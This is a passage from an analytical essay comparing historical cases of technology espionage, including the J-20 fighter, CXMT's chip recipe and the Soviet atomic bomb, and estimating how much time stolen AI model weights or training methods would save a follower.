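Heiding and Inglis believe that foreign rivals have made progress "by theft rather than by innovation". Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, who study military technology, took nearly the opposite view in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, a 2019 article in *International Security*. They argued that modern weapons have become so complex that a state can steal the plans and still fail to build an equally good copy.

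Complex machines are harder to copy because their parts affect one another. A machine with ten parts has 45 pairs that could interfere with each other, and one with 1,000 parts has 499,500. Engineers find many of these problems only by building and testing, and much of what they learn never gets into the drawings. That knowledge is spread across teams and suppliers, so no single employee has all of it. A spy who steals the drawings may therefore still not know how to make the machine work.

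Gilli and Gilli compared two attempts to match a rival's new weapon. Britain launched a new kind of battleship, HMS *Dreadnought*, in 1906, and Germany had its own in service about three years later. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005, and China's answer, the J-20, followed in 2017. Gilli and Gilli thought the J-20 was still inferior to the F-22, despite extensive Chinese espionage. Early J-20s flew with Russian engines because China had trouble making good enough ones.

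ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, seems to have similar protection. It disclosed in 2023 that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology, but said it did not consider the loss material to its business. A company has good reason to play down a theft. Still, one of ASML's most advanced machines has more than 100,000 parts, and the company relies on suppliers such as the German optics company Zeiss for some of the hardest to make, so a thief would need the suppliers' know-how as well.

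CXMT's history partly supports both sides. The 12 pages seem to have mattered a lot, as Heiding and Inglis would expect, but CXMT also had to hire people who knew how to use them, and it still took seven years. An organisation's know-how is hard to steal by copying files, but a follower can hire some of the people who have it.

The two sides also look at different kinds of competition, military and commercial. A military follower has to get very close to the frontier, because a fighter that is almost as good as its opponent may still lose, whereas a turbine or a memory chip only has to be good enough for its price. Even in weapons, a lack of know-how delays a determined follower but doesn't stop it permanently. China has since fitted the J-20 with domestically made engines.

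### How much time spies saved the Soviet bomb

The Soviet atomic bomb is unusual because historians have estimated how much time espionage saved. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own 49 months later. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American project, gave the Soviets a detailed description of its plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was essentially a copy. In 1951, a US congressional committee concluded that spies had saved the Soviet programme at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimated the saving at one to two years.

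By Holloway's estimate, the Soviet Union would have needed 61 to 73 months without the spies, so espionage shortened its lag by between a fifth and a third. Having the bomb's design did not save more time because the Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and separate plutonium, which took most of the four years. Its scientists also repeated many of the American calculations, partly in case the stolen information was false.

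These figures are expert judgements, since nobody can test how the Soviet programme would have gone without Fuchs. But they fit what is known about the Soviet scientists' own ability. In 1951 the scientists tested a bomb of their own design that was lighter and more powerful than their copy of the American one.

### Model weights compared with chip recipes

Stolen model weights would resemble AMSC's software much more than Samsung's recipe. CXMT had to build a factory and then adjust hundreds of steps until enough of its chips worked. A thief who has a model's weights can load the file onto suitable chips and get answers as good as the original's. Gilli and Gilli's argument hardly applies here, because the file contains all the complexity and the thief does not have to understand it.

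| What the thief took | What the thief still needed | Effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|
| AMSC's source code | Almost nothing | Gone for that version of the software |
| Samsung's recipe (alleged) | A factory, equipment and experienced engineers | Still about seven years for that chip |
| The American bomb design | Uranium, reactors and plutonium plants | Shorter by one to two years |
| Model weights (hypothetical) | Chips and software to run the model | Mostly gone until the leader improves its model |
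| AI training methods (hypothetical) | Chips, data and skilled researchers | Probably shorter by weeks or months |

Training methods are more like the recipe. A researcher may be able to state an idea in one sentence, but a follower still has to make it work with its own data, code and chips. The success of a large training run also depends partly on experience, such as recognising early that something has gone wrong. Without a factory to make the chips, the chip designs that Linwei Ding took from Google would be even harder to use than training methods.

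AI developers can adopt a new method much faster than a chipmaker can. DeepSeek released a reasoning model about four months after OpenAI announced o1, apparently without stealing anything, while CXMT needed seven years even with Samsung's recipe. An AI experiment may take days or weeks, and Chinese AI developers already employ strong researchers, whereas CXMT started without a laboratory.

This speed lets a follower put a stolen method to use quickly, but it also means the follower would probably have worked the method out soon anyway, so the theft would save less time. If spying shortened an eight-month lead by the same proportion as it did the Soviet lag, the follower would gain about 1.6 to 2.6 months. In the earlier example, stealing the weights cut the same lead by seven months. One case from the 1940s is a poor basis for a forecast, and a method that greatly reduced the need for chips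 could be worth much more to a Chinese developer than this proportion suggests.

The contrast is also limited because a stolen model soon becomes outdated, whereas Sinovel's copied software could go on running turbines for years. To build a successor, the thief would need the same training methods and experience as any other follower.

A follower that also wanted the experience could hire people, as CXMT did, but this would be more expensive in AI. Junior researchers at the leading American developers earn about twice as much as DeepSeek's, and prosecutors say that CXMT paid its recruits three to five times their Samsung salaries. A similar offer to an American developer's staff would be about six to ten times what DeepSeek pays its own. Few companies could afford that for a whole team, but a government could pay for a handful of people. Sinovel needed only one AMSC employee, and investigators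 traced CXMT's recipe mainly to one engineer with a notebook.
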